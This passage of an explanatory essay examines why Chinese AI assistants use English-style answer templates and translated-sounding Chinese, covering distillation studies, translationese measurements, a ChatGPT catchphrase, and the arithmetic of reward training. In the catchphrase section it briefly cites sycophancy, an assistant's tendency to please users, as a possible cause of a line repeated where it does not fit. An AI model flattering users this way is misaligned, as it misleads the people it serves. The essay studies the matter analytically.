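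The same researchers nearly ran the experiment needed to answer this question. They fine-tuned Yi-6B, 01.AI's smaller base model, on part of their dataset and compared it with several chat models, including 01.AI's own Yi-6B-Chat. The two assistants shared a base model, but Yi-6B-Chat learned from 01.AI's examples, with their introductions, bullet points and conclusions, while the new model learned largely from Chinese writing on the internet. On 200 real questions, readers judged more than 60% of the new model's answers to be at least as good as those of the comparison models. However, they judged only overall quality. Counting the scaffolds, headings and closing summaries in both assistants' answers would show whether the examples had made the difference, though other steps in Yi-6B-Chat's training could also have contributed.

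All of these datasets are open and date from 2023 or early 2024. They show that GPT-written Chinese was easy to obtain and that people trained models on it, but not how much of it went into commercial assistants such as Qwen or DeepSeek, then or later.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Controlled experiments in English show that a model can pick up another model's style from example answers alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, using the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

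A classifier can rely on any difference, so these figures don't show that the students copied headings or summaries. Sun and colleagues tested layout separately in answers from five commercial assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They replaced all the text with a placeholder, keeping only formatting such as bold, headings and lists. A classifier identified the right assistant 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and 97.1% with the complete answers. When they instead removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was 88.9%. Layout is therefore distinctive enough to serve as evidence of copying, although wording is much more distinctive.

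"Overall" was one of the words that most distinguished GPT-4o, and it is used much like the Chinese 总之. Training a model on GPT-4o's answers would expose it to many examples of that way of summing up.

Four base models were much harder to identify from formatting alone, with 38.5% accuracy against 25% by chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that base models mostly write plain text, which would mean that most layout habits come from later training. But in *The Last Fingerprint*, the base version of one Llama model used more markdown than the version trained to follow instructions. The prompts may explain the difference, since *The Last Fingerprint* used essay topics, while Sun and colleagues had the base models continue excerpts from web pages.

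For Chinese, the most relevant test is one in which Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the assistants' answers. They trained new classifiers on the rewritten text, with these results:

| Text given to the classifier | Correct assistant identified (of five) |
|---|---|
| Original English answers | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

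Translating an answer into Chinese replaces every word, so the assistant must be identifiable from something else. Sun and colleagues point to meaning, such as how much background an answer gives. But a translator will normally also keep the order of the points, the headings and the final paragraph. Summarising removes most of these, and accuracy in identifying the assistant dropped sharply when answers were summarised. The layout may therefore have helped identify the assistant, but the test doesn't separate its effect from that of the content.

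If the translator of a dataset like the Chinese version of Alpaca keeps a closing summary that an English-trained model wrote, the Chinese model therefore learns from it just as it would from one written in Chinese. The test is weaker evidence of how these assistants answer questions asked in Chinese, because all the answers were originally in English.

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports a similar result for translation but not for paraphrase. A word-based classifier correctly identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after a paraphrase, and 29.0% after a deliberate change of style. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were trained on paraphrased text, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. A developer who has another model restyle the examples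 could therefore hide much of the evidence of where they came from.

A student model's grammar also carries traces of its teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) compares sequences of word classes, such as adjective, noun, verb, and finds that students keep some of the sequences their teacher uses often. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tracked such traces through later training. They recorded each candidate teacher's sequences of three to five word classes, dropped those that all the candidates used at similar rates, and checked whether a student was unusually close to one candidate.

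In all 13 publicly documented training runs examined, the student moved towards its teacher at fine-tuning and remained closer to it than at the start after every later stage, including preference training and reinforcement learning. The method was also tested on 12 models that other groups had built from students of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both maths and conversation prompts, although ten of them had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without seeing any more of R1's answers.

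The later training didn't consistently strengthen the resemblance. On one set of maths problems, seven of the 12 models were closer to R1 than their immediate parent had been, and on another, only three were. A habit a model learns from examples can therefore last through reward training that doesn't favour it. However, the prompts were mainly English, and a run of five words is much smaller than the plan of a whole answer. Nobody has tested whether a Chinese closing summary lasts in the same way.

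### How much do Chinese models resemble GPT-4o?

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure copying in finished models, several of them Chinese. They collected answers to general, mathematical and everyday prompts, mainly in English, and compared each with the answer from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An AI judge rated how similar the two answers were in style, logical structure and detail, and gave an overall score from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The table shows the overall scores and, for the maths prompts, the separate style scores out of 2.

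| Model | Overall similarity to GPT-4o | Style similarity, maths only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 1.85 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.14 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 1.59 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 | 1.77 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 1.88 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 1.66 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 | 1.73 |
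| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 1.57 |

Lee and colleagues take high scores as a sign of distillation, and conclude that most well-known models show a good deal of it, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Among the Chinese models, Qwen is almost as similar to GPT-4o as GPT-4o's earlier version is, while Doubao is among the least similar of all the models. The style scores rank the models differently. On maths, DeepSeek-V3's style was less similar to GPT-4o's than Claude's was, and Qwen2.5 72B's was more similar than the earlier GPT-4o's was.

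The similarity scores don't reliably show which model copied which. To validate them, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data and found that its score rose with each pass. Because they tested the model on the same data they had trained it on, the result shows that copying raises the score, but not whether a score can be high without copying.

Another of their own results suggests that it can. DeepSeek openly trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. When Lee and colleagues compared these models with R1 on maths problems, their similarity scores were between 3.24 and 3.78. Every model in the table except Llama scored higher than that when compared with GPT-4o on the same collection of problems. The two sets of scores use different reference models, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but models known to have been trained on R1's outputs should stand out more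 clearly.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the weakness with student models whose teachers the researchers had chosen. For each of 19 small models, they tried to pick the right teacher out of four by comparing texts. Using measures of shared wording and meaning, they did well when the teacher was Llama 3.3 but never identified OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B when it was the teacher. A student's text can evidently resemble another model's more than its teacher's.

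Their own method compares the student with an earlier version from before the suspected copying, measuring how much more probability the student assigns to a candidate teacher's text. It identified the right teacher for all 19, and in a separate test it worked after as few as 32 training examples. But it requires the teacher's reasoning. For seven publicly released models trained on R1's outputs, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers. This is a serious obstacle because closed models often hide their reasoning, and the templates appear in final answers.

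Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied the method to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. The researchers call this result preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. Even a firm answer about R1's general origins wouldn't explain its headings.

### Other reasons for models to sound alike

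Models can resemble each other without either having trained on the other's answers. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the answers of five of six models, then tested them on the answers of the sixth. The classifiers assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of AI-written text. But they also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as a model designed to learn from GPT. A classifier has to choose one of the models it was trained on, and its choice doesn't show which model influenced the other.

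One possible reason is that people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so any developer that trains on recent web pages will pick some of them up. Lee and colleagues also tested whether models were confused about who had made them. A base version of Qwen2.5 often identified itself as GPT, and base models in general were more confused than versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers attribute this largely to AI-written text on the internet. If that text also taught models the template, base models from before ChatGPT's release should use it less than newer ones when given the same few sample answers.

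Assistants might also resemble each other because their developers hire the same labelling firm, give raters similar instructions, or use the same AI judge. Even without shared raters, answers could converge if each company's reward model gives slightly higher scores to long, orderly ones. In either case, the resemblance should grow during preference or reward training, whereas copied examples should produce it earlier, during fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues found that traces of a teacher model appear at fine-tuning, but they examined grammar and chose models whose teachers they already knew.

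People can also copy a format by hand. 01.AI's engineers wrote their own answers and took only the arrangement from LIMA, an English dataset, so a test for distillation might not detect a teacher model. This is the best-documented route by which an English format has reached a Chinese assistant, and it didn't require any text from an English-trained model.

Qiu and colleagues' comparison suggested that a shared stock closing is more useful than shared lists for telling these explanations apart. Timing would also help. If a Chinese assistant already used one particular foreign model's unusual closing right after fine-tuning, copying would be a much better explanation than shared taste.

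Distillation has become a diplomatic issue. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The dispute is about how Chinese models became so capable so quickly. Even a proven accusation wouldn't show where a company's assistant got its style, because the company could use a foreign model to generate code and maths solutions and still write its own examples of how to answer everyday questions.

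Distillation also can't explain how the template began. It could have spread the template to other assistants, but ChatGPT was already producing structured Chinese answers with summaries in the winter of 2022–23, before these Chinese datasets existed.

HC3 would allow a fairly direct test of whether the templates spread through example answers. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a base model on its Chinese human answers and another on ChatGPT's, then ask both copies the same new questions. The two sets of training answers would have to be matched for length. If only the second copy framed its answers with 首先 and 总之, the habit would have come from the examples. It would be best to use a base model from before ChatGPT's release, which couldn't have learned the habit from ChatGPT's text on the web.

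## Why does the Chinese sound translated?

A model that learns from an English-trained assistant's answers may pick up translated-sounding Chinese along with the layout. But the translated sound could also come from ordinary translations in the model's training data, or from the model working internally with concepts closer to English than to Chinese. The best experiments support translations in the training data as a cause, but they tested models on translation tasks, and an assistant answering a Chinese question has no English text to translate.

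Linguists have used the word *translationese* since the 1980s for the traces that translation leaves in a text. Some are odd phrases that a reader notices. Others are statistical, such as a slightly high rate of prepositions, and can't be seen in a single sentence. *Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats translationese as a matter of degree, because some translations read naturally and some untranslated texts sound foreign.

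### Chinese words on English skeletons

The essay *Where the "AI Flavor" in Chinese Writing Actually Comes From* argues that AI味 is largely translationese. Its examples come from the writer's conversations with AI, and its main evidence is that the odd sentences translate easily back into English. The table shows three of its patterns, plus one involving prepositions.

| Pattern | Translated-sounding Chinese | English skeleton | More ordinary Chinese |
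|---|---|---|---|
| Physical verb for thinking | 你的三条反馈我都接住了。 | I caught all three pieces of your feedback. | 你这几条我都收到了。 |
| Abstract noun as subject | 工程上的现实比这些数字难看。 | The engineering reality is uglier than these numbers. | 实际跑起来，效果没有这些数字好看。 |
| Verdict before a colon | 原因很简单：缓存满了。 | The reason is simple: the cache is full. | 因为缓存满了。 |
| Surplus preposition | 在此次比赛中，他获得了冠军。 | In this competition, he won the championship. | 这次比赛他拿了冠军。 |

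The sentence about engineering reality and the rewrite 你这几条我都收到了 ("I've received these points of yours") come from the essay. The other Chinese sentences are invented examples.

接住 literally means to catch something, such as a ball. English speakers have long said that they "catch" a point, but Chinese speakers normally say that they received it or made a note of it. Chinese does have its own physical images for thinking. Instead of saying that somebody has "pierced" an argument, the essay suggests saying that the conclusion 站不住脚 (literally, "can't keep its footing"). An editor therefore can't simply delete every physical verb, and has to know which images Chinese speakers already use.

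In the engineering example, an abstract phrase is the subject and 难看 ("ugly") ends the sentence, so the reader never learns what went wrong. The essay's rewrite says that different companies' systems don't line up. The colon pattern is weaker evidence of English influence. The essay acknowledges that critics of English prose dislike "The answer is clear:" too, and Chinese columnists wrote 原因很简单 ("the reason is simple") long before AI assistants. The preposition example is correct and would suit a news report. The construction becomes a fault only when an assistant keeps adding 在……中 ("in the course of") to simple statements.

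A useful test for translated-sounding Chinese is whether the assistant uses a pattern much more often than Chinese writers do. Translating a sentence back into English is a poor test by itself, because natural Chinese can also match English word for word, as 我喜欢咖啡 matches "I like coffee".

Chinese readers have argued about Europeanised prose for a century. The essay cites Lu Xun, who used the term translationese, and Wang Xiaobo, who attacked the style. But Lu Xun also defended literal translation, partly because he wanted Chinese to absorb foreign sentence patterns, and some of those patterns are now normal. An assistant's Chinese should therefore be compared with what people write today.

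Zhu and colleagues provide such a baseline for early ChatGPT, using 6,586 answers that people and ChatGPT gave to the same Chinese questions. Prepositions made up 2.9% of the words in the human answers and 4.3% in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's prepositional phrases were also longer, averaging 9.9 characters compared with 6.3. The researchers interpreted this as an English preference and suggested that it might come from the mostly English training text.

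Conjunctions rose even more, from 1.3% of words to 3.6%. Much of this rise seems to come from 和 ("and") rather than from the connectives that structure an answer. Conjunctions that mark a sequence were rarer in ChatGPT's answers, though the software may have classed 首先 ("first") as an adverb and not counted it. Formality could explain part of the difference in prepositions. Formal Chinese probably contains more prepositions whoever writes it, and ChatGPT seldom used the colloquial 跟 for "and" or particles such as 吧 and 呢.

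### Measuring an English accent

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six open models describe the subjects of 3,722 popular Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French. (This is not the Guo who led the HC3 study.) For each language, they compared the whole collection of descriptions with what Wikipedia's editors had written.

For vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) is a word's share of the human text, Q(w) its share of the model's text, and M(w) the average of the two, then

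- D(P‖M) = the sum over all words of P(w) × log(P(w) / M(w))
- divergence = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Suppose 和 and 跟 were the only words in the language, and people used each half the time while a model used 和 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence would be about 0.15, or 15%. It would be zero if the model used both equally.

For syntax, software drew the grammatical links between the words of each sentence as a tree. It labelled each word with its class, such as noun or verb, and then twice expanded the label to take in the neighbouring words. Two sentences count as similar if they share many labels. The syntactic divergence is the average similarity within the human text, plus the average similarity within the model's text, minus twice the average similarity between the two. These are the Chinese results, in percent:

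| Text compared with human Chinese | Vocabulary divergence | Syntactic divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Other human Chinese | 25.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 34.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 41.0 | 23.3 |

The two models from Alibaba, a Chinese company, had the least natural Chinese syntax. The score measures how much a model's text differs from human Chinese, not how closely it resembles English. Qwen1.5's English was also the furthest from human writing, so part of its score probably reflects a general machine style.

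The evidence of an English accent concerns Llama 3.1, the model closest to human Chinese. Even its sentence structures were more like human English than human Chinese. Guo and colleagues counted some typical English patterns in 40,000 word sequences from each kind of text:

| Pattern and example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and": 真诚和直接 (sincere and direct) | 37 | 4 | 22 |
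| Pronoun and passive verb: 他被释放 (he was released) | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Noun framed by prepositions: 在此次比赛中 (in this competition) | 300 | 3 | 22 |

The models' Chinese also became less natural when the researchers wrote the instructions in English but asked for Chinese. All six models were small, and their successors may do better.

Chinese developers don't seem to have had an advantage in translation either. *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News* (Kong and Macken, 2025) found no significant differences between language models from Chinese companies and those from foreign ones. Linguistic features still distinguished the machine translations from original Chinese news almost perfectly.

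### Literal translations as training examples

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, traced some of this to supervised fine-tuning. To measure how common it was, they had five models translate 200 English documents, including news, research papers and social media comments, into Chinese. They gave some models more than one prompt, which brought the total to 1,800 translations. Three expert translators marked the passages that followed the English too literally. A translation counted as having significant translationese if these passages made up more than a fifth of it.

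On average, 45% of the documents had this problem. The share was 76% for Mistral 7B, a general chat model, and 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model. For GPT-4, it was more than 40%. Unnatural sentence structure was about twice as common as unnatural phrasing. One phrasing error was 猫将遭受夜盲症 for "cats suffer night blindness". 遭受 is a dictionary translation of "suffer", but Chinese speakers wouldn't normally use it for getting an illness. The corrected version was 猫会患上夜盲症.

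GPT-4 could write more naturally than this. When it polished its own translations, the share with significant translationese fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for natural language in the original request was less reliable, and in one comparison the share rose from 50% to 53%. The researchers concluded that the models could produce natural Chinese but had learned to stay close to the source when translating.

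The models could have learned translationese from their training examples. The translators checked a sample of ALMA's training data and found significant translationese in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples. Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three versions of a translation dataset. One had the original translations, one had direct translations by GPT-4, and one had the original translations polished by GPT-4.

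The expert translators ranked the Chinese output of the three Llama models, with 1 as the best rank. The model trained on polished examples averaged 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the original examples and 2.2 for the one trained on GPT-4's direct translations. The direct translations serve as a control and show that learning from GPT-4 wasn't enough to improve the Chinese. A developer who trained a model on such translations would mostly have kept the problem.

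Leaving out bad examples also helped. The researchers ranked the examples by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and removed those with the highest scores. Removing up to 40% made the translations more natural, and removing 20% also improved their estimated accuracy.

Perplexity can be misleading, however, because a model may itself be biased toward translationese. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on idiomatic Chinese translations, and it still assigned higher probabilities to literal ones. Their model was given the English source, which makes a literal translation easier to predict, whereas Li and colleagues withheld the source. The translators' rankings in *Lost in Literalism* are therefore stronger evidence than its perplexity scores.

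The experiment shows that literal examples make a model translate more literally, but not that they make a chatbot's everyday Chinese sound translated. Li and colleagues also didn't test pretraining or reinforcement learning. Still, the early Chinese assistants trained on translated Alpaca answers would have learned from translated examples of how to answer Chinese questions. A direct test would train one copy of a model on such answers and another on native Chinese answers with the same content.

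### Faults that raters don't notice

Preference training could remove translationese only if raters notice it. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The study covers German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto, with English for comparison, so any conclusion about Chinese is an inference.

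For German, the researchers trained a classifier to tell European Parliament speeches given in German from human translations of English ones. It was right 99.8% of the time. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write similar speeches directly in German. The classifier marked 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. A native speaker who judged single sentences flagged none of Gemini's.

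The contrast is weaker than it looks. The native speaker, one of the researchers, read only 60 German sentences from several sources. The same person flagged 37.5% of Llama's sentences, which would fit three out of eight, so Gemini's zero probably means none out of about eight. A reader who flags 30% of such sentences on average would still flag none out of eight about 6% of the time. The classifier also had an easier task, because it judged passages of around 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than single sentences.

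Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has removed the most noticeable signs of translation, and the details of the German make this explanation more convincing. The word *äußerst* ("extremely") is a sign of translated German, and the models mostly avoided it. *Auch* ("also") is more frequent in original German, but the models' use of it was closer to that of translations. A reader can object to a strange word, but hardly anyone would notice that a page has too few uses of *auch*. The annotators mostly commented on unusual words and combinations.

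If Chinese works the same way, raters would reject an answer containing 单腿哑火 ("single leg misfires") but accept one with a few too many uses of 和 or 在……中. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn little or no penalty for the second answer. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues tried to check their measures against human judgement, their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

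This would explain why preference training leaves some translationese in place, but not why it would add more. It would add more only if raters liked translationese or something that comes with it, such as a formal tone.

Readers are better at spotting translated-sounding Chinese when they can compare it with the original. Liu and colleagues showed three graduate students an English text with two Chinese translations, one deliberately literal and one idiomatic. The students' majority vote identified the literal one 92% of the time. The task was much harder with ordinary machine translations, where all five annotators agreed on only 39 of 150 pairs. People who rate an assistant's Chinese answers have no English original, and they may care more about whether an answer is correct than whether it sounds translated.

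### Can AI judges hear it?

Liu and colleagues also built an automatic measure, the translationese-index, which can score a single translation. They trained one small model on literal translations and another on idiomatic ones. The index is

- log P(translation according to the literal model) − log P(translation according to the idiomatic model)

Both probabilities depend on the English source. If the two logarithms were −40 and −46, the index would be 6. With natural logarithms, that means the literal model assigns the translation about 400 times the probability that the idiomatic model does. Both models were trained on the same subjects and genres, so the effects of these should largely cancel out.

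When the five annotators agreed on which of two translations had more translationese, the best versions of the index matched their choice 84.6% of the time. Two general models used as judges, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, matched it 84.6% and 79.4% of the time, and a reward model that the researchers trained for this purpose matched it 76.9% of the time. When the annotators split three to two, the two general models matched the majority only 62.2% and 57.7% of the time.

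So an AI judge can often recognise obvious translationese when asked, but that is different from preferring or penalising it when choosing the better answer. Common automatic scores for translation quality correlated only weakly with the index, so a high score doesn't guarantee natural Chinese.

A researcher could test a judge's preference by translating a human-written Chinese answer into English and back, then having the judge compare the two versions. Both would need the same content and about the same length. If the judge chose the back-translated version more often than Chinese readers did, translationese would be an artifact of the reward model or AI judge.

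### Training on the difference

Guo and colleagues trained models on pairs like these. They took human-written answers from Chinese datasets of essays and questions as the preferred answers, and translated them into English and back to make the rejected ones. The labels don't depend on what raters notice, because the researchers know which version is which. They applied direct preference optimization to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, using rejected answers made by either model.

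The gains were mostly modest. The table shows each model's divergence from human Chinese before training and the lowest figure it reached afterwards.

| Model and task | Vocabulary, before → after | Syntax, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, questions | 28.05 → 28.01 | 12.19 → 9.44 |
| Qwen2, questions | 28.09 → 26.92 | 12.25 → 10.78 |
| Llama 3.1, essays | 34.89 → 34.56 | 12.63 → 11.75 |
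| Qwen2, essays | 41.45 → 40.58 | 22.66 → 21.46 |

Llama's syntax improved by almost a quarter on questions, while its vocabulary hardly changed. The paper describes the improvements as consistent, but one version of the training slightly worsened Llama's vocabulary on essays, from 34.89 to 35.06. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test rose slightly in every case, so the training made the models' Chinese more natural without weakening their general knowledge.

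Before training, for example, Llama ended the contest in a story about a table-tennis game with 胜利者被宣布出来, a literal version of "the winner was announced". Chinese speakers rarely use the passive this way. After training, it wrote that the person who clamped the balls fastest had won.

The result shows that preference training can reduce translationese if the pairs isolate it, but it is little evidence of how the habit began. The training may not help with the rest of the template. The preferred essays came from a collection of compositions, so a model could learn from them to write sentences that sound more Chinese and still keep the school essay's closing summary.

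### Does the model work in English?

People often say that an assistant thinks in English and then translates. Studies of models' internal computation give this some support. A language model computes each word through many layers, and researchers can compare the intermediate results with different languages. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wendler and others found that concepts inside Llama 2 were closer to English than to other input languages. Valentini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schut, Gal and Farquhar, which found that multilingual models pass through English-like representations even when the prompt is in another language. The effect was stronger in models with less diverse pretraining.

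This could explain some word choices. If the intermediate result is close to the English "catch", the later layers may produce 接住 where a Chinese speaker would say 收到. It is less clear how this would explain the word order of a whole sentence, since a concept can be close to an English word without being part of an English sentence.

The alternative explanation is that models were trained on a lot of translated Chinese and imitate it. Valentini and colleagues consider both explanations and don't claim to have separated them, but their results for Greek and Pashto slightly favour this one. Both models produced less translationese in these languages than in German and Spanish, although they had much less text to learn from. If working through English were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data contain fewer translations into Greek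 and Pashto.

They also mention other possibilities, including the freer word order of Greek and Pashto and the greater similarity of German and Spanish to English. The Pashto classifier was also less reliable, with 87.5% accuracy. Chinese is hard to place in this comparison because it has plenty of text, probably including many translations, but is very unlike English.

The Qwen results are also evidence against the idea that models' Chinese sounds translated simply because they were trained on too little Chinese. Guo and colleagues expected Qwen to have been trained on more Chinese than Llama, yet Qwen's Chinese was less natural. They suspect the cause is AI-written text in Qwen's pretraining data, a kind of text Llama's developers say they avoided. But neither company has published the full composition of its data, and the models differ in many other ways.

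Li and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. GPT-4 wrote more natural translations when asked to polish, so any internal reliance on English can't have forced it to be literal. Changing the examples also changed how literally the smaller models translated. Translated text is therefore the better-supported cause, at least for translation, while internal reliance on English may or may not affect the final wording. Both explanations could be true, since a model that relies on English internally might learn literal Chinese especially quickly.

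A developer with fully documented training data could settle much of this question by training two copies of a model, one on the original data and one with the translated Chinese replaced by the same amount of native Chinese. If the second copy's Chinese still sounded translated, internal processing would become a much stronger explanation.

### "I will catch you steadily"

The most famous example of odd AI Chinese is 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily", which ChatGPT uses to tell people it is ready to talk about their feelings. Zeyi Yang reported on it for WIRED in May 2026, and Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* summarised the report for the technology site Futurism. Chinese users had turned the phrase into a meme, with pictures of ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall. OOMOL's *Prompt Gallery* includes a prompt for a comic in which a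 model developer becomes furious because the phrase has appeared in an otherwise perfect AI-generated picture.

The phrase 接住 may be a translation from English. The essay on AI味 treats it as a literal rendering of "catch", and English speakers do comfort people with "I've got you". But it could also come from Chinese self-help writing, which already uses 接住 to describe "catching" a person's emotions. Counting the phrase in Chinese counselling and self-help texts from before ChatGPT would show how unusual it was.

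The other explanation, which Wilkins takes from WIRED, is *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps repeating a few outputs. On this account, raters unknowingly favoured familiar phrases, and training then made those phrases too common. Max Spero, cofounder of the AI-detection company Pangram, told WIRED that developers don't know how to teach a model that a good line stops being good after ten uses. Machine Heart's *Why ChatGPT Repeats ‘I’ll Steadily Catch You’* adds another possible cause, sycophancy, the tendency to please users. That might explain why a user who asked for help with a product document got the same line at the end.

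Translation could explain the wording, and reward training could explain how often it appears and how badly it sometimes fits. But a phrase can become a tic without being translated. Wilkins reports that ChatGPT also uses 砍一刀 ("cut the price once") with Chinese users, an advertising line from the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo. If the same process made both phrases common, it doesn't depend on English.

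Machine Heart reports that the phrase has appeared in the output of several other models, including Claude. They could have learned it from ChatGPT-written text on the web, or their developers' raters could have liked similar reassurance. Because the phrase is now a meme, people post more examples of it, which makes it look more common than it is.

Wilkins reports no explanation from OpenAI. The company could investigate the phrase much as it investigated its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins, by counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese answers from successive versions of the same model. It could also check whether the reward model gave answers higher scores for including the phrase.

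## How can reward training turn a slight preference into a habit?

Reward training can make a habit common even if raters only slightly prefer it. Suppose a model uses the template in 30% of its Chinese answers, and raters choose a templated answer over a plain one with the same content 55% of the time. With typical settings, reward training could raise the template's share to 76% or even 96%. The 30% and 55% are hypothetical, but the calculation is the same for any language.

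### From 55% to 76%

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score, or reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

- P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. For the templated answer to win 55% of the time, its reward has to be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would therefore score each templated answer 0.20 above its plain equivalent.

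The optimization step then looks for the mix of answers with the highest value of

- average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the new model gives every answer the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the two models move apart. The number β sets how heavily this drift counts against the reward. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two kinds of answer, this means that

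- new odds of the template = old odds × e^(reward gap/β)

A 30% share corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If β is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by about 7.4, which gives odds of 3.2 and a share of 3.2/4.2, or 76%. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of templated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |
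| 0.01 | about 520 million | almost 100% |

Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 0.1, going from 30% to 76% raises the average reward by about 0.09 and the penalty by about 0.05, for a net gain. Beyond 76%, each increase adds more penalty than reward. Values of β from different developers are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

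### What happens to the other 45%

Although raters chose the plain answer 45% of the time, users would get it only 4% of the time at β = 0.05. Slocum and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 80% of people prefer one of two answers that were equally likely at the start. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time, because the formula raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a model trained only to maximize reward, with no penalty for drift, would always give the majority's answer, even if the split were 51% to 49%.

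Overruling the minority is useful when the minority is wrong. In HH-RLHF, an English preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. If so, giving the majority extra weight removes noise. But when people choose each of two synonyms about equally often, neither choice is a mistake. A natural writer would keep using both words, while an optimized model would use one of them nearly all the time. When the researchers trained a small Mistral model on HH-RLHF, its two-sentence stories about a doctor often gave the doctor the same name.

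Reward training can also remove a habit. By the same arithmetic, if raters chose the plain answer 55% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would cut the template from 30% of answers to 5%. So if Chinese raters disliked the template even slightly, and the reward model learned this, a fully optimized assistant would seldom use it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same best solution under these assumptions, although it uses no separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives an answer's implicit reward in DPO as β × ln(new probability/old probability). To match a 55% preference, the implicit rewards of the two kinds of answer must differ by 0.20. When β is 0.1, this again means multiplying the odds by 7.4. The implicit reward is undefined for answers that the starting model would never give, and unreliable for very unlikely ones. DPO also learns from a fixed set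 of pairs, so its results in practice may differ from the formula.

### When the template spreads, and when it doesn't

The calculation assumes that the reward gap is the same for every question, that the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, and that training reaches the best solution. If training stops early, the change may be smaller. Nothing changes if the gap is zero or the starting model never uses the template. A rare template can also remain fairly rare after a large increase. With β = 0.1 and the same 55% preference, a template used in 1% of answers rises to 7%.

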